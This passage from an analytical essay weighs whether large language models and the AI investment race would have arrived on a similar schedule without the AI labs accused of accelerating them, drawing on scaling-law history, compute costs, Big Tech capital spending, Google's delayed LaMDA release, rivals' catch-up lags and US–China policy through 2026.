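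The larger of these two changes came from Google researchers, with no obvious help from people worried about AI risk. The second, known as Chinchilla scaling, came from DeepMind in 2022 and corrected advice in a 2020 OpenAI paper. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it made training 3.7 times as efficient. On this accounting, the accused labs contributed little to training efficiency before 2023. But the accounting excludes methods that make a trained model more useful, such as RLHF, which Habryka blamed for the surge of investment.

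The results also expose a weakness in the argument that academic research would have produced deep learning anyway. If an idea helps mainly at large scale, a university group may find it and see only a modest gain. Academics could afford to invent the transformer, for example, but not to train models large enough to show how useful it was. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes a similar distinction between where researchers first discover an improvement and the scale at which they get its full benefit.

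Both findings are less certain than they look. Epoch AI points out that the comparison extrapolates from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude, and thinks that much of the progress usually credited to algorithms came from better training data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were working at large scale. With fixed budgets, they might have found ones that made better use of small training runs, as academic labs do to some extent today. If so, algorithmic progress without the big labs might have taken a different direction and slowed less than Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply.

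### Scaling laws before OpenAI's

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as its developers add data, parameters or compute. Developers can use it to estimate how much a bigger model will improve before paying to train it, which makes the investment less risky. OpenAI published its well-known scaling laws for language models in January 2020, but others had found similar patterns earlier.

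In December 2017 Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, reported experiments at Baidu, the Chinese search company, that had used roughly 50 years of GPU time. They trained networks on larger and larger portions of a data set in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech. In all four, the error followed a power law:

error = α mᵝ

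Here m is the number of training examples, α depends on the problem and the model, and β is a negative number that sets how fast the error falls. They found values of β between −0.07 and −0.35. For translation it was about −0.128, so ten times as much data cut the error by about a quarter, and halving it would have taken about 225 times as much. Better designs lowered α but left β unchanged. (The transformer may be an exception, since Gundlach and colleagues found that it improves faster with compute than the LSTM does.)

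Other researchers were close to the same result. Hestness and colleagues cite a 2001 language experiment whose errors seem to follow a power law, and several groups reported power laws in the amount of data between 2015 and 2018. In September 2019, four months before OpenAI's paper, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) set out to predict a model's error from both its size and its data. This is about as clear a case of multiple discovery as there is in deep learning, and Baidu was 25 months ahead of OpenAI.

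The teams were not fully independent. The 2019 paper builds on the Baidu experiments. Hestness and colleagues cite an earlier Baidu speech system, Deep Speech 2, whose errors had also fallen as a power law with more data. Dario Amodei, the first-named author on that project, later co-wrote OpenAI's scaling paper and co-founded Anthropic, so one of the people accused of accelerating AI had worked on both lines of research. But at least half a dozen groups reported such curves, and it is hard to believe that the regularity would have gone unnoticed for long without Amodei.

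Finding the scaling curve cost much less than acting on it. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu wrote that their results underscored the importance of continued scaling, and Baidu had money and engineers, but OpenAI trained GPT-3 first. The Baidu paper is good evidence that the knowledge was overdetermined. It is also evidence that a rich company could have that knowledge for over two years without paying to train a model like GPT-3.

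### Was there enough compute for GPT-4 by 2020?

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, make the boldest version of the hardware argument. In *The future of AI is already written*, Matthew Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend technological determinism, the view that physical constraints and economic incentives largely fix which technologies appear and in what order. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a GPT-4-level model only became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, and they see the short gap as evidence that inventions follow quickly once the conditions are in place.

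They don't show their working, but a rough version is easy to reconstruct. A common estimate of GPT-4's training compute is 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI gives 1.6 × 10²⁵ for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which it describes as similar. The training took 90 to 100 days, according to Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. The number of chips needed is

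N = F ÷ (p × u × t)

where F is the total number of operations, p is a chip's top speed, u is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and t is the training time. Nvidia's A100, which went on sale in 2020, does about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If u is a third and t is 95 days (8.2 million seconds), N is about 24,000, close to the widely reported figure of 25,000.

Epoch's price data imply that an A100 cost about $13,000 in 2025 dollars, so the chips would have cost roughly $0.3 billion. The same data suggest that a dollar spent on P100s in 2016 bought about a tenth as much performance as a dollar spent on A100s. The table compares these costs with Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue. The 2018 cost assumes that performance per dollar improved steadily between the two chips.

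| Year | Cost of enough chips | Nvidia's data-centre revenue, fiscal year ending the next January | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About $3 billion | $0.8 billion | More than 300% |
| 2018 | About $1 billion | $2.9 billion | About a third |
| 2020 | About $0.3 billion | $6.7 billion | About 5% |

The costs are in 2025 dollars and the revenue isn't adjusted for inflation, so the shares are slightly too high. Servers, buildings and electricity would have added to the cost. The table still broadly supports the claim, since nobody could have bought enough chips in 2016, but one customer could have done so in 2020 without taking much of the supply. The date depends on how large a share counts as "available". A buyer willing to take a third of Nvidia's data-centre output could have started in 2018, which would make the gap four years instead of two.

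The weak step is the inference from the two-year gap. The gap shows that at least one organisation, OpenAI, moved quickly after the chips became available, but OpenAI is one of the accused. Whether it accelerated progress depends on when the next organisation would have trained such a model if nobody else had done so first. We know only OpenAI's date, 2022, and the gap would be two years whether the next organisation had been ready in 2023 or in 2032.

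Matthew Barnett and colleagues have better evidence for their other examples than for GPT-4. For aluminium smelting, they name two inventors, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, who independently found the same process in the same year. For GPT-4, they name one developer. Later models of similar size don't count as independent inventions, since their developers had seen ChatGPT succeed. They also grant that human choices can delay a technology, so their essay supports only the "eventually" version of premise 1.

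### Ideas, compute and large language models

If progress came mostly from compute, the defense requires that someone else would have paid for that compute, but if it came mostly from ideas, someone else with the right researchers might have been enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in training compute at about 5 times a year and cites an estimate of 2 to 6 times a year for algorithmic efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, compute then accounts for 47% to 70% of the combined growth. The actual range is much wider, because the estimates of software progress that Epoch AI reviewed run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year when their margins of error are included.

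*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives compute an even larger role among the best models. The paper uses scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and separates the effects of training compute, release date and developer. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. The compute behind the top model rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements shared across the industry were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Private know-how mattered more for small models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others.

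This suggests that any one lab's special skill was replaceable at the frontier, as long as another company had as much compute. It doesn't show that another company would have bought the compute. All the models date from when ChatGPT was new or already famous, and a statistical breakdown of their scores can't show why their developers had started spending.

Universities could not have filled the gap by about 2024, the date in the middle column for large language models. With chips improving by 30% to 49% a year, chips that cost $300 million in 2020 would fall to $3 million between about 2031 and 2038, and that is still a lot for a university. Better algorithms would have brought that date forward, perhaps by many years. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured improvement in algorithms appears only when somebody pays for large training runs. A model as capable as ChatGPT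 needed less compute than GPT-4, so universities could have afforded one sooner, though even GPT-3 cost millions of dollars.

Cheap chips and academic research therefore support the claim that someone would eventually have built large language models. Google developed the transformer, and the scaling curves came from several places. But budgets had to grow more than threefold every year, and neither cheap chips nor academic research supplied the funding. The claim that equally capable models would have existed by about 2024 depends on whether a large company would have provided the money without OpenAI's example.

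## Would large technology companies have paid for it anyway?

The largest technology companies could easily have afforded GPT-3. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from Rethink Priorities, estimates that OpenAI spent about $12 million on compute for the final training run, and about $49 million counting failed attempts and preliminary experiments. In 2020, Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $183 billion, Microsoft $143 billion and Facebook (now Meta) $86 billion. It is much less clear that any of them would have spent the money on a model like GPT-3, because until the end of 2022 they mostly used language models to improve products they already had.

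### Early spending on deep learning

Google started a deep learning team, Google Brain, in 2011, a year before AlexNet. Google co-founder Sergey Brin recalled in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025) that the team belonged to his division and that he told its leader, Jeff Dean, to do whatever he wanted. When Dean reported that a network could tell cats from dogs, Brin thought little more than "oh, okay, cool". Google was rich enough to fund this kind of work without expecting much from it.

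After AlexNet, companies began to compete for the researchers. *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021) describes how Geoffrey Hinton and his two students auctioned their new company, DNNresearch, from a hotel at Lake Tahoe in December 2012. Baidu had already offered $12 million. Metz writes that Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then a two-year-old start-up, joined the bidding by email. The company had three employees and no products, but Google won the auction at a price that Coinlive's *2012 180 days that changed the destiny of mankind* reports had reached $44 million within hours.

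In December 2013 Facebook hired Yann LeCun to head a research centre, and by the following month Amazon had set up its own laboratory (Braun, 2014). Besides money, Google offered Hinton the chance to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's, Peter Norvig of Google told MIT Technology Review. The Economist's *Million-dollar babies* (2016) reports that the technology giants spent about $8.5 billion on deals in 2015 as they expanded in AI, four times as much as in 2010. Hinton's group would clearly have found a wealthy buyer if DeepMind had never existed.

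Google also designed its own AI chips. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that the company did so because it had working speech recognition but not enough chips to offer it to two billion people. Google announced the resulting chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), in 2016. The transformer had a similar origin, since the researchers behind it were trying to improve translation. Google soon put transformer models into its search engine, and Pichai credits them with some of the biggest gains in search quality of that period.

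Companies therefore had enough ordinary commercial motive to pay for the chips and the transformer, which is the best evidence for this part of the defense. But Google could improve how its search engine interpreted queries without a model that writes essays, so these motives gave it little reason to build one at GPT-3's scale. Brin admitted that Google "underinvested" after publishing the transformer paper and didn't take the idea seriously enough to scale up the compute. Rethink Priorities similarly concluded that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power for a model like GPT-3, but apparently didn't realize how useful it would be or how predictably language models improve with size. Baidu's scaling curves had evidently not convinced the people who controlled the budgets.

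### The chatbot that Google kept private

Google had a chatbot, Meena, long before ChatGPT. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report from March 2023, traces it to a side project the engineer Daniel De Freitas began around 2018. Google described Meena in a 2020 paper. De Freitas's team wanted at least a limited release, but a former product manager said Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

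Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, joined the project, and the team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. In May 2021 Pichai presented recorded conversations in which it answered questions as if it were Pluto or a paper aeroplane. De Freitas and Shazeer also tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users. Google ran experiments but wouldn't offer a public demonstration, and both men left late in 2021 to start a chatbot company, Character. According to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had concluded that LaMDA was sentient, Google considered a release again in May 2022 but dropped the idea when his claim caused controversy inside the company. Google then let the public try only a restricted version, in an app called AI Test Kitchen.

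Those involved give different reasons for the delay. Kantrowitz's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* reports that Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, blamed fear of bad publicity, especially after users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to praise Hitler in 2016. In the Washington Post's *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, who had left Google, denied that the company had been cautious at all and said it had been unwilling to undermine its existing revenue. Both reasons could be true. Search advertising brought in most of Alphabet's revenue, and a start-up had no such business to lose. The fear for advertising now looks exaggerated, though nobody at Google could have known that in 2021. Big Technology reported that Google's search revenue rose 15% to $56.56 billion in the third quarter of 2025,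 when ChatGPT had 800 million users.

Pichai said that Google had no version of LaMDA fully trained with RLHF in 2022, and that the version he saw was too toxic to release. This is directly relevant to the charge against the safety community because it supports Habryka's guess that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling language models. However, it is one executive's recollection, four years later, of why his company came second.

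Pichai thinks Google would soon have released a chatbot anyway. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that in 2025 he put the delay at "maybe a few months", but in 2026 he said on Cheeky Pint that it might have been nine. Nemade believes Google would have kept the technology to itself if OpenAI hadn't pushed it to release. Pichai knew the company's plans in 2022 but has an interest in making OpenAI's lead look small, while Nemade had stopped working on the chatbot in 2020. The repeated refusals fit Nemade's view better, though AI Test Kitchen suggests Google was at least moving towards a release.

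Character released chatbots in 2022, before ChatGPT, so Google's caution had not kept them off the market. In August of that year Meta opened a chatbot, BlenderBot 3, to the American public, and in November it took down Galactica, a language model for scientific text, three days after launch because users had shown that it made up false science. None of these products set off an investment race. A world without OpenAI would still have had public chatbots in 2022, but it might not have had one good enough to alarm Google.

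### The reaction to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with little publicity. Soon afterwards, Lemoine told TheWrap (*Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*) that Google would release LaMDA if a rival product became a real threat. Google declared a "Code Red" and told one of its AI teams in an internal memo to prioritize a response to ChatGPT, as Fortune (2023) reported. On 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, based partly on De Freitas and Shazeer's work. Google said that, given the excitement, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Google's wealth had hardly changed in those weeks, but its executives now had a competitor to worry about.

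The next day Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, before GPT-3 existed, and was now investing billions more. A defender can fairly point out that a rich company was willing to pay for large models before they made money. But the money went to one of the accused labs, and nobody knows whether Microsoft would have funded a similar effort elsewhere. Pichai suspects that owning the coding website GitHub let Microsoft see early how fast the models were improving, a sign that Google missed.

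Lemoine had also predicted that LaMDA would easily beat ChatGPT, but he was wrong. Google's early AI products embarrassed the company, notably when its search engine recommended eating glue and rocks. Pichai concedes that Google was behind on the best language models, and he thinks outsiders recognized its recovery with Gemini 2.5, released in 2025. That December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red over Gemini 3. By May 2026, Gemini had 900 million regular users, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Google had enough money and expertise to catch up, but it took more than two years, so LaMDA was probably not the finished equivalent of ChatGPT that some accounts describe.

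### Capital spending before and after 2022

The table shows the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Capital spending is what a company pays for long-lasting assets such as buildings, servers and chips. The figures for 2015 to 2024 come from Voronoi, a website that publishes charts. The 2025 figure is from Goldman Sachs, as reported by investingLive (2026), and the 2026 forecast is from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

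| Year | Combined capital spending | Average growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $24 billion | |
| 2020 | $94 billion | 32% |
| 2024 | $224 billion | 24% |
| 2025 | $360 billion | 61% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $720–740 billion | About 100% |

The sources define capital spending slightly differently. Fitzgerald's figures imply about $250 billion for 2024, which would make the jump in 2025 smaller. Spending has still clearly accelerated. In the third quarter of 2026, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. With Oracle included, the total has grown by 70% a year since GPT-4's release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*. Alphabet used to spend about $30 billion a year. It spent $52.5 billion in 2024, according to *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise*, and now expects to spend $195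 to $205 billion in 2026.

Much of the money has gone to Nvidia. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres supplied $107.6 billion of this, and net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Data-centre revenue for that quarter was 16 times the total for the whole fiscal year that ended in January 2021.

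Large technology companies were already spending heavily before ChatGPT. If their total spending had kept growing at the 32% a year of 2015 to 2020, it would have reached about $490 billion in 2026, two-thirds of the current forecast. But most of the earlier spending went to things other than training language models, including cloud computing for business customers and, at Amazon, warehouses. Few companies can sustain 32% growth for 11 years, and the rate had already fallen by 2024. Even today, much of the investment doesn't directly advance the best models. Epoch AI estimates that five large companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and thinks most AI compute probably goes to uses outside the frontier labs.

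John Dinsdale of Synergy Research, a firm that tracks data centres, told CIO Dive that spending and new capacity had "ballooned" since ChatGPT's launch. To the extent that ChatGPT caused this increase, the companies' budgets fail premise 2 just as the newer chips do. Defenders can still argue that any equally successful chatbot would have led to the same increase.

### How quickly rivals matched OpenAI's models

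After OpenAI released a leading model, rivals usually matched it within about a year. The GPT-3 lags below come from Rethink Priorities and are measured from GPT-3's publication. The other lags are measured between public release dates. The last leading model listed, o1-preview, was the first widely available reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. "Matched" is a loose judgement in every case, since models have different strengths.

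| Leading model | Model that roughly matched it | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Gopher, DeepMind (December 2020) | 7 months |
| GPT-3 | OPT-175B, Meta (May 2022) | 23 months |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Gemini Ultra, Google (February 2024) | 11 months |
| GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic (March 2024) | 12 months |
| GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B, Meta (July 2024) | 16 months |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek (January 2025) | 4 months |

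More recently, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

DeepMind and Anthropic were two of the fastest followers, but they don't help the defense much because they are among the accused. Google built Gemini after merging Google Brain with DeepMind. Meta, which had ample money and no origins in the accused labs, took 23 months to match GPT-3 and 16 months to match GPT-4. Other companies matched GPT-3 sooner, but their earliest comparable models that Rethink Priorities lists date from May 2021, a year after OpenAI's paper.

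These lags probably understate how long the world would have waited without a leader. A company with no leader to follow has to become convinced that a large model is worth the cost, and then build it. A follower sees the leader's results, so it needs almost no time to be convinced. It can also build faster, because it knows roughly what to build and can often use published methods and software. In Rethink Priorities' case studies, publicity about GPT-3 did more than anything else to speed up similar models. Meta's final training run cost about $1.7 million, a seventh of what OpenAI's cost for GPT-3, partly because chips had improved and partly because more of the know-how was public.

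A short lag can also mean that the follower was already working on the same thing. DeepMind had begun to enlarge its language models before GPT-3 came out, so some of its progress towards Gopher was independent of GPT-3. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of o1-preview and published little about how it had trained the model, but DeepSeek caught up in four months. Either knowing that the method worked was enough, or DeepSeek had already been pursuing something similar, and the release dates aren't enough to tell which.

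Rethink Priorities' best guess was that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor its scaling laws, another developer would have discovered one or the other about 6 months later, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. This supports the claim that equally capable models would have existed by about 2024. But the estimate is one researcher's judgement. It also removes only two papers and leaves DeepMind among the other developers, while the charge concerns a world without the labs.

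The large companies' money made a huge AI effort very likely once someone had shown that a language model could attract users and threaten search. It had much less influence on when someone would show this. Google had the chips, the transformer and a working chatbot, but didn't release the chatbot until a competitor had released one. According to Pichai, Google would have released it in 2023 under its own plans. According to Nemade, Google would have waited until another company took the risk, and Google's revenue doesn't indicate when that would have been.

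## Would rivalry between states have driven it anyway?

A government can pay for an AI model out of fear that a rival will build one first, even if the model won't earn back its cost, so states might have supplied the money that Google hesitated to spend. This helps the overdetermination defense only if governments acted early enough to matter, and for reasons that didn't come from the accused labs.

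The table puts the main state actions in order, each with an important private result that came before it.

| State action | Earlier private result | Gap | Did the state lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's "Internet+" AI plan, May 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 2 months | Partly, since the plan carried out an order from 2015 |
| China's national AI plan, July 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, May 2017 | 2 months | No, though officials built on earlier plans |
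| US National Security Commission on AI, August 2018 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, May 2017 | 15 months | No |
| Wu Dao 2.0, a state-funded Chinese model, June 2021 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 12 months | No |
| US chip export controls, October 2022 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 29 months | Yes, compared with ChatGPT, but in order to slow China down |
| China's draft rules for generative AI, April 2023 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 4 months | No |
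| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 6 months | No |

A gap of two months doesn't prove that the first event caused the second, and the best-known case, AlphaGo, is the hardest to judge.

### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, a board game that people in China have played for thousands of years. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, in a book extract published by the Asia Society, compares the effect on China to that of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into the space race. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese world champion, and the Chinese authorities blocked live coverage, according to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017). On 20 July the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a plan to make China the world's primary AI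 innovation centre by 2030.

According to an article republished by CNAS (2017), two professors who advised the Chinese government told the New York Times that the matches had spurred politicians to invest. Their account is better evidence of the matches' influence than the timing is. The State Council finished its strategy on 8 July, six weeks after Ke Jie's last game. A ministry could hardly have drafted a national strategy and got the rest of the bureaucracy to agree to it in that time, though the 2016 match left more time.

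But Chinese officials already had an AI policy by then. In May 2016 they issued a three-year plan under a State Council order from 2015, before either match. In the plan, which CSET translated as *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, they wanted China to reach international parity by 2018 and to build computing clusters for "ultra-large-scale deep learning". Most of the projects were practical, such as smart homes, self-driving cars and security cameras.

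The research programme in the 2017 plan also had a source other than AlphaGo. In 2016 the engineer Pan Yunhe published *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016), whose keywords include big data, crowd intelligence, cross-media, human-machine hybrid intelligence and autonomous systems. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of the plan, the same five themes, in slightly different words, head the list of theories and technologies for 2020. According to CSET, Pan later led the plan's 27-member advisory committee. These proposals probably gained political backing sooner because of AlphaGo.

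Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), who translated the plan, argued in *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* that another motive was the science ministry's desire to use AI to stay relevant as it lost influence. Creemers called the plan "not a moonshot" and compared it to a list for Santa, with many wishes and little on how to achieve them. His co-authors thought that private companies would probably put China among the leaders in several AI applications by 2030, with or without a government plan.

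Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets, according to *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018). Kai-Fu Lee writes that Chinese venture capitalists answered the government's call by supplying 48% of the world's AI venture funding in 2017, more than American investors supplied. But the year was more than half over when the government published its plan, so some of that investment must have had other causes.

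To the extent that AlphaGo mattered, it weakens the defense, because DeepMind is one of the accused labs, and a rivalry it helped to start can't count as an independent cause under premise 2. A defender could reply that somebody else would soon have beaten a Go champion, and Facebook was working on a Go program at the time. The 2015 order is a stronger reply, because it suggests that China would have had a national AI policy by about 2020 anyway, though probably with less money and urgency.

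### Before 2017

Rivalry explains very little of what happened before AlphaGo. Until then, almost all the important research took place in the United States, Britain and Canada, according to Newsweek (2019), and these three allies were not racing each other. China's State Council admitted in the 2017 plan that the country lacked "major original results" in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Governments paid for much of the academic work behind deep learning, but mostly as ordinary science funding.

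States had already competed to develop AI in the 1980s. Japan began its Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers in 1982, and the US military responded a year later with its own programme. Both relied heavily on hand-written rules and logic. Despite this rivalry and plenty of public money, neither produced anything like modern AI. Rivalry can increase funding without showing officials which method will work, and before 2012 few of them would have chosen neural networks.

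### The American commission and the chip controls

In August 2018, 13 months after China published its plan, the US Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Many in Washington still thought the government was doing too little. In 2019 Scola and Savage asked in *‘We are being outspent. We are being outpaced’* whether America's laissez-faire approach was enough against China. A Council on Foreign Relations article called for a surge of focus and funding on the scale of the response to Sputnik, and described AlphaGo's 2016 victory as China's Sputnik moment. AlphaGo, a game-playing program built by one private company, had therefore helped to alarm the Chinese government, whose plan then alarmed the Americans.

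The commission delivered its final report in March 2021, ten months after GPT-3. It urged Congress to raise civilian spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026.

The US export controls of October 2022 are the clearest case of a government acting before ChatGPT caused wider alarm. Eight weeks before ChatGPT came out, the Commerce Department barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100, or the equipment to make them, without a licence. The department justified the rule by citing the chips' use in weapons and supercomputers, and it evidently already understood that computing power mattered.

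However, the defense depends on causes that would have produced rapid progress, and this rule was meant to hold back one of the two main competitors. Rivalry between states may speed up the leader while slowing the follower. The controls made a Chinese substitute for the American labs less likely to arrive on time.

### Chinese language models before ChatGPT

The best evidence for the defense comes from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research body funded by the Chinese government. In March 2021 it unveiled Wu Dao 1.0, a set of four models built by more than 100 scientists from Chinese universities and institutes, according to Synced (2021). On 1 June it unveiled Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Du wrote in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI* (2021) that senior members of the academy believed they were in a race.

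The parameter count exaggerates how far they had come. Wu Dao 2.0 was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks. Most of its parameters were idle at any step, so it needed far less compute than an ordinary model of the same size. The main language model in Wu Dao 1.0 had only 2.6 billion parameters. *Large Language Models for Chinese* reports that this model matched or beat GPT-3 on tasks in Chinese and English, but a model about one-seventieth of GPT-3's size is unlikely to have done so on all tasks.

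Still, a publicly funded body had brought together the researchers and machines to train very large models 18 months before ChatGPT, and it had no search advertising business to protect. Its lead researcher, Tang Jie of Tsinghua University, also had a motive unrelated to OpenAI. According to Tsinghua University, his team built a database linking Chinese and English knowledge in 2013 because computers had so little to learn from in languages other than English. A country with over a billion Chinese speakers would eventually have wanted a good Chinese-language model.

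The timing is less helpful to the defense. Both versions of Wu Dao came after GPT-3, and commentators immediately compared them to it. Wu Dao shows that the Chinese state could pay for large models within a year of an American demonstration, but not that it would have done so if OpenAI had published nothing. The academy also never produced anything with ChatGPT's effect on the public or on investors.

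China's internet regulator responded to ChatGPT by publishing draft rules on 11 April 2023 that would make companies submit public chatbots for a security assessment. Later that month the Communist Party's leaders called for attention to developing general AI. But the most important Chinese response came from a hedge fund, High-Flyer. It announced its own large model on the same day as the draft rules, then set up a new company, DeepSeek, to build it, as High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained in 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023).

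### What DeepSeek's founder said

In a second interview, given in July 2024 and translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said most Chinese companies were used to following rather than innovating. People often put China one or two years behind the United States, he said, "but the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation". Most Chinese companies copied the design of Meta's Llama and concentrated on applications. He said they had treated scaling like Moore's law, waiting at home for better technology to "fall out of the sky", although generations of Western-led researchers had worked to create it.

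Liang said that Chinese companies lacked confidence and knew too little about organising talented people. He didn't blame a lack of money, and pointed to the profits of ByteDance and Tencent. High-Flyer paid for everything, and DeepSeek's only serious obstacle was the ban on advanced chips. Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers needed twice as much compute as the leaders because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and that less efficient use of data perhaps doubled this to four times as much.

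This is strong evidence that Chinese companies mostly followed American demonstrations, since Liang knew the industry from the inside, though he also had a reason to contrast DeepSeek with the industry's imitators. DeepSeek itself is partly a counterexample, because by then it had designed a new form of attention, the transformer's central mechanism, that cut memory use to 5–13% of the usual amount. It aimed at AGI, had no evident ties to the safety community, and employed researchers trained in China. In a world without the accused labs, a company like DeepSeek might have become one of the first to try. High-Flyer already had about 10,000 A100 chips, but it didn't announce a large model until four months after ChatGPT.

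Liang seems to have given investors a similar account of the chip shortage in July 2026. According to minutes described in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and had about a twentieth of their computing power. Neither Liang nor the company had confirmed the minutes, and a founder raising money for chips has reason to stress how few he has. But the state newspaper China Daily wrote in *Chinese AI strengthening economic resilience* (2026) that Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, had largely closed a gap of six to 12 months. Even if that is right, it shows only that China can follow quickly.

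### State measures in 2025 and 2026

Both governments now describe AI as a contest. The US government's page on *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* refers to "a race to achieve global dominance". President Trump ordered the plan on 23 January 2025, three days after DeepSeek released R1 but before the stock market reacted to it, so the order was probably not a response to DeepSeek. In November 2025 he launched the Genesis Mission, which uses national laboratories' data and supercomputers for AI in science. The mission is closer to a state programme than anything the United States had before ChatGPT, but it began three years after ChatGPT's release.

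American policy in 2026 has mixed encouragement with mild oversight. An order of 2 June asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). On 29 September, Trump signed another order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*). The vice president said the same day that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). That week, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

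China's State Council decided on 29 June 2026 to speed up work on very large computing clusters and to support companies' basic and frontier research (Wei 魏, *国务院常务会议解读*, 2026). Much of Chinese AI policy still concerns the use of AI in industry. For example, the industry ministry's plan for software aims to get AI coding tools into more than 20,000 large software companies by 2028 (*China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge*, 2026).

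These measures make it very likely that AI development would continue if the accused labs closed tomorrow. Each government expects the other to continue, and China has several capable developers of its own. Rivalry therefore supports the claim that companies would eventually be competing to build AGI, perhaps by the late 2020s. It is much weaker evidence that they would have been competing by the mid-2020s, because nearly all of these measures came after the companies had begun.

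### State money and company money

Reliable totals for government spending on AI are scarce, particularly for China, but the available figures suggest that companies spend far more. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $16 billion a week on capital investment. The American commission recommended $32 billion a year, which would cover about two weeks of that spending.

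DeepSeek's funding followed the same order on a smaller scale. A lab accused of accelerating AI moved first, private investors followed, and most of the state money came last. Liang's wealth funded DeepSeek until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model "spooked" the company into seeking outside money, according to The Information. Its first round raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Liang put in 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion, and the national AI investment fund 1 billion, or less than 2%, according to Sinocism (2026). State-backed investors were more prominent in the second round that autumn, which raised nearly $16 billion according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that they included the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom.

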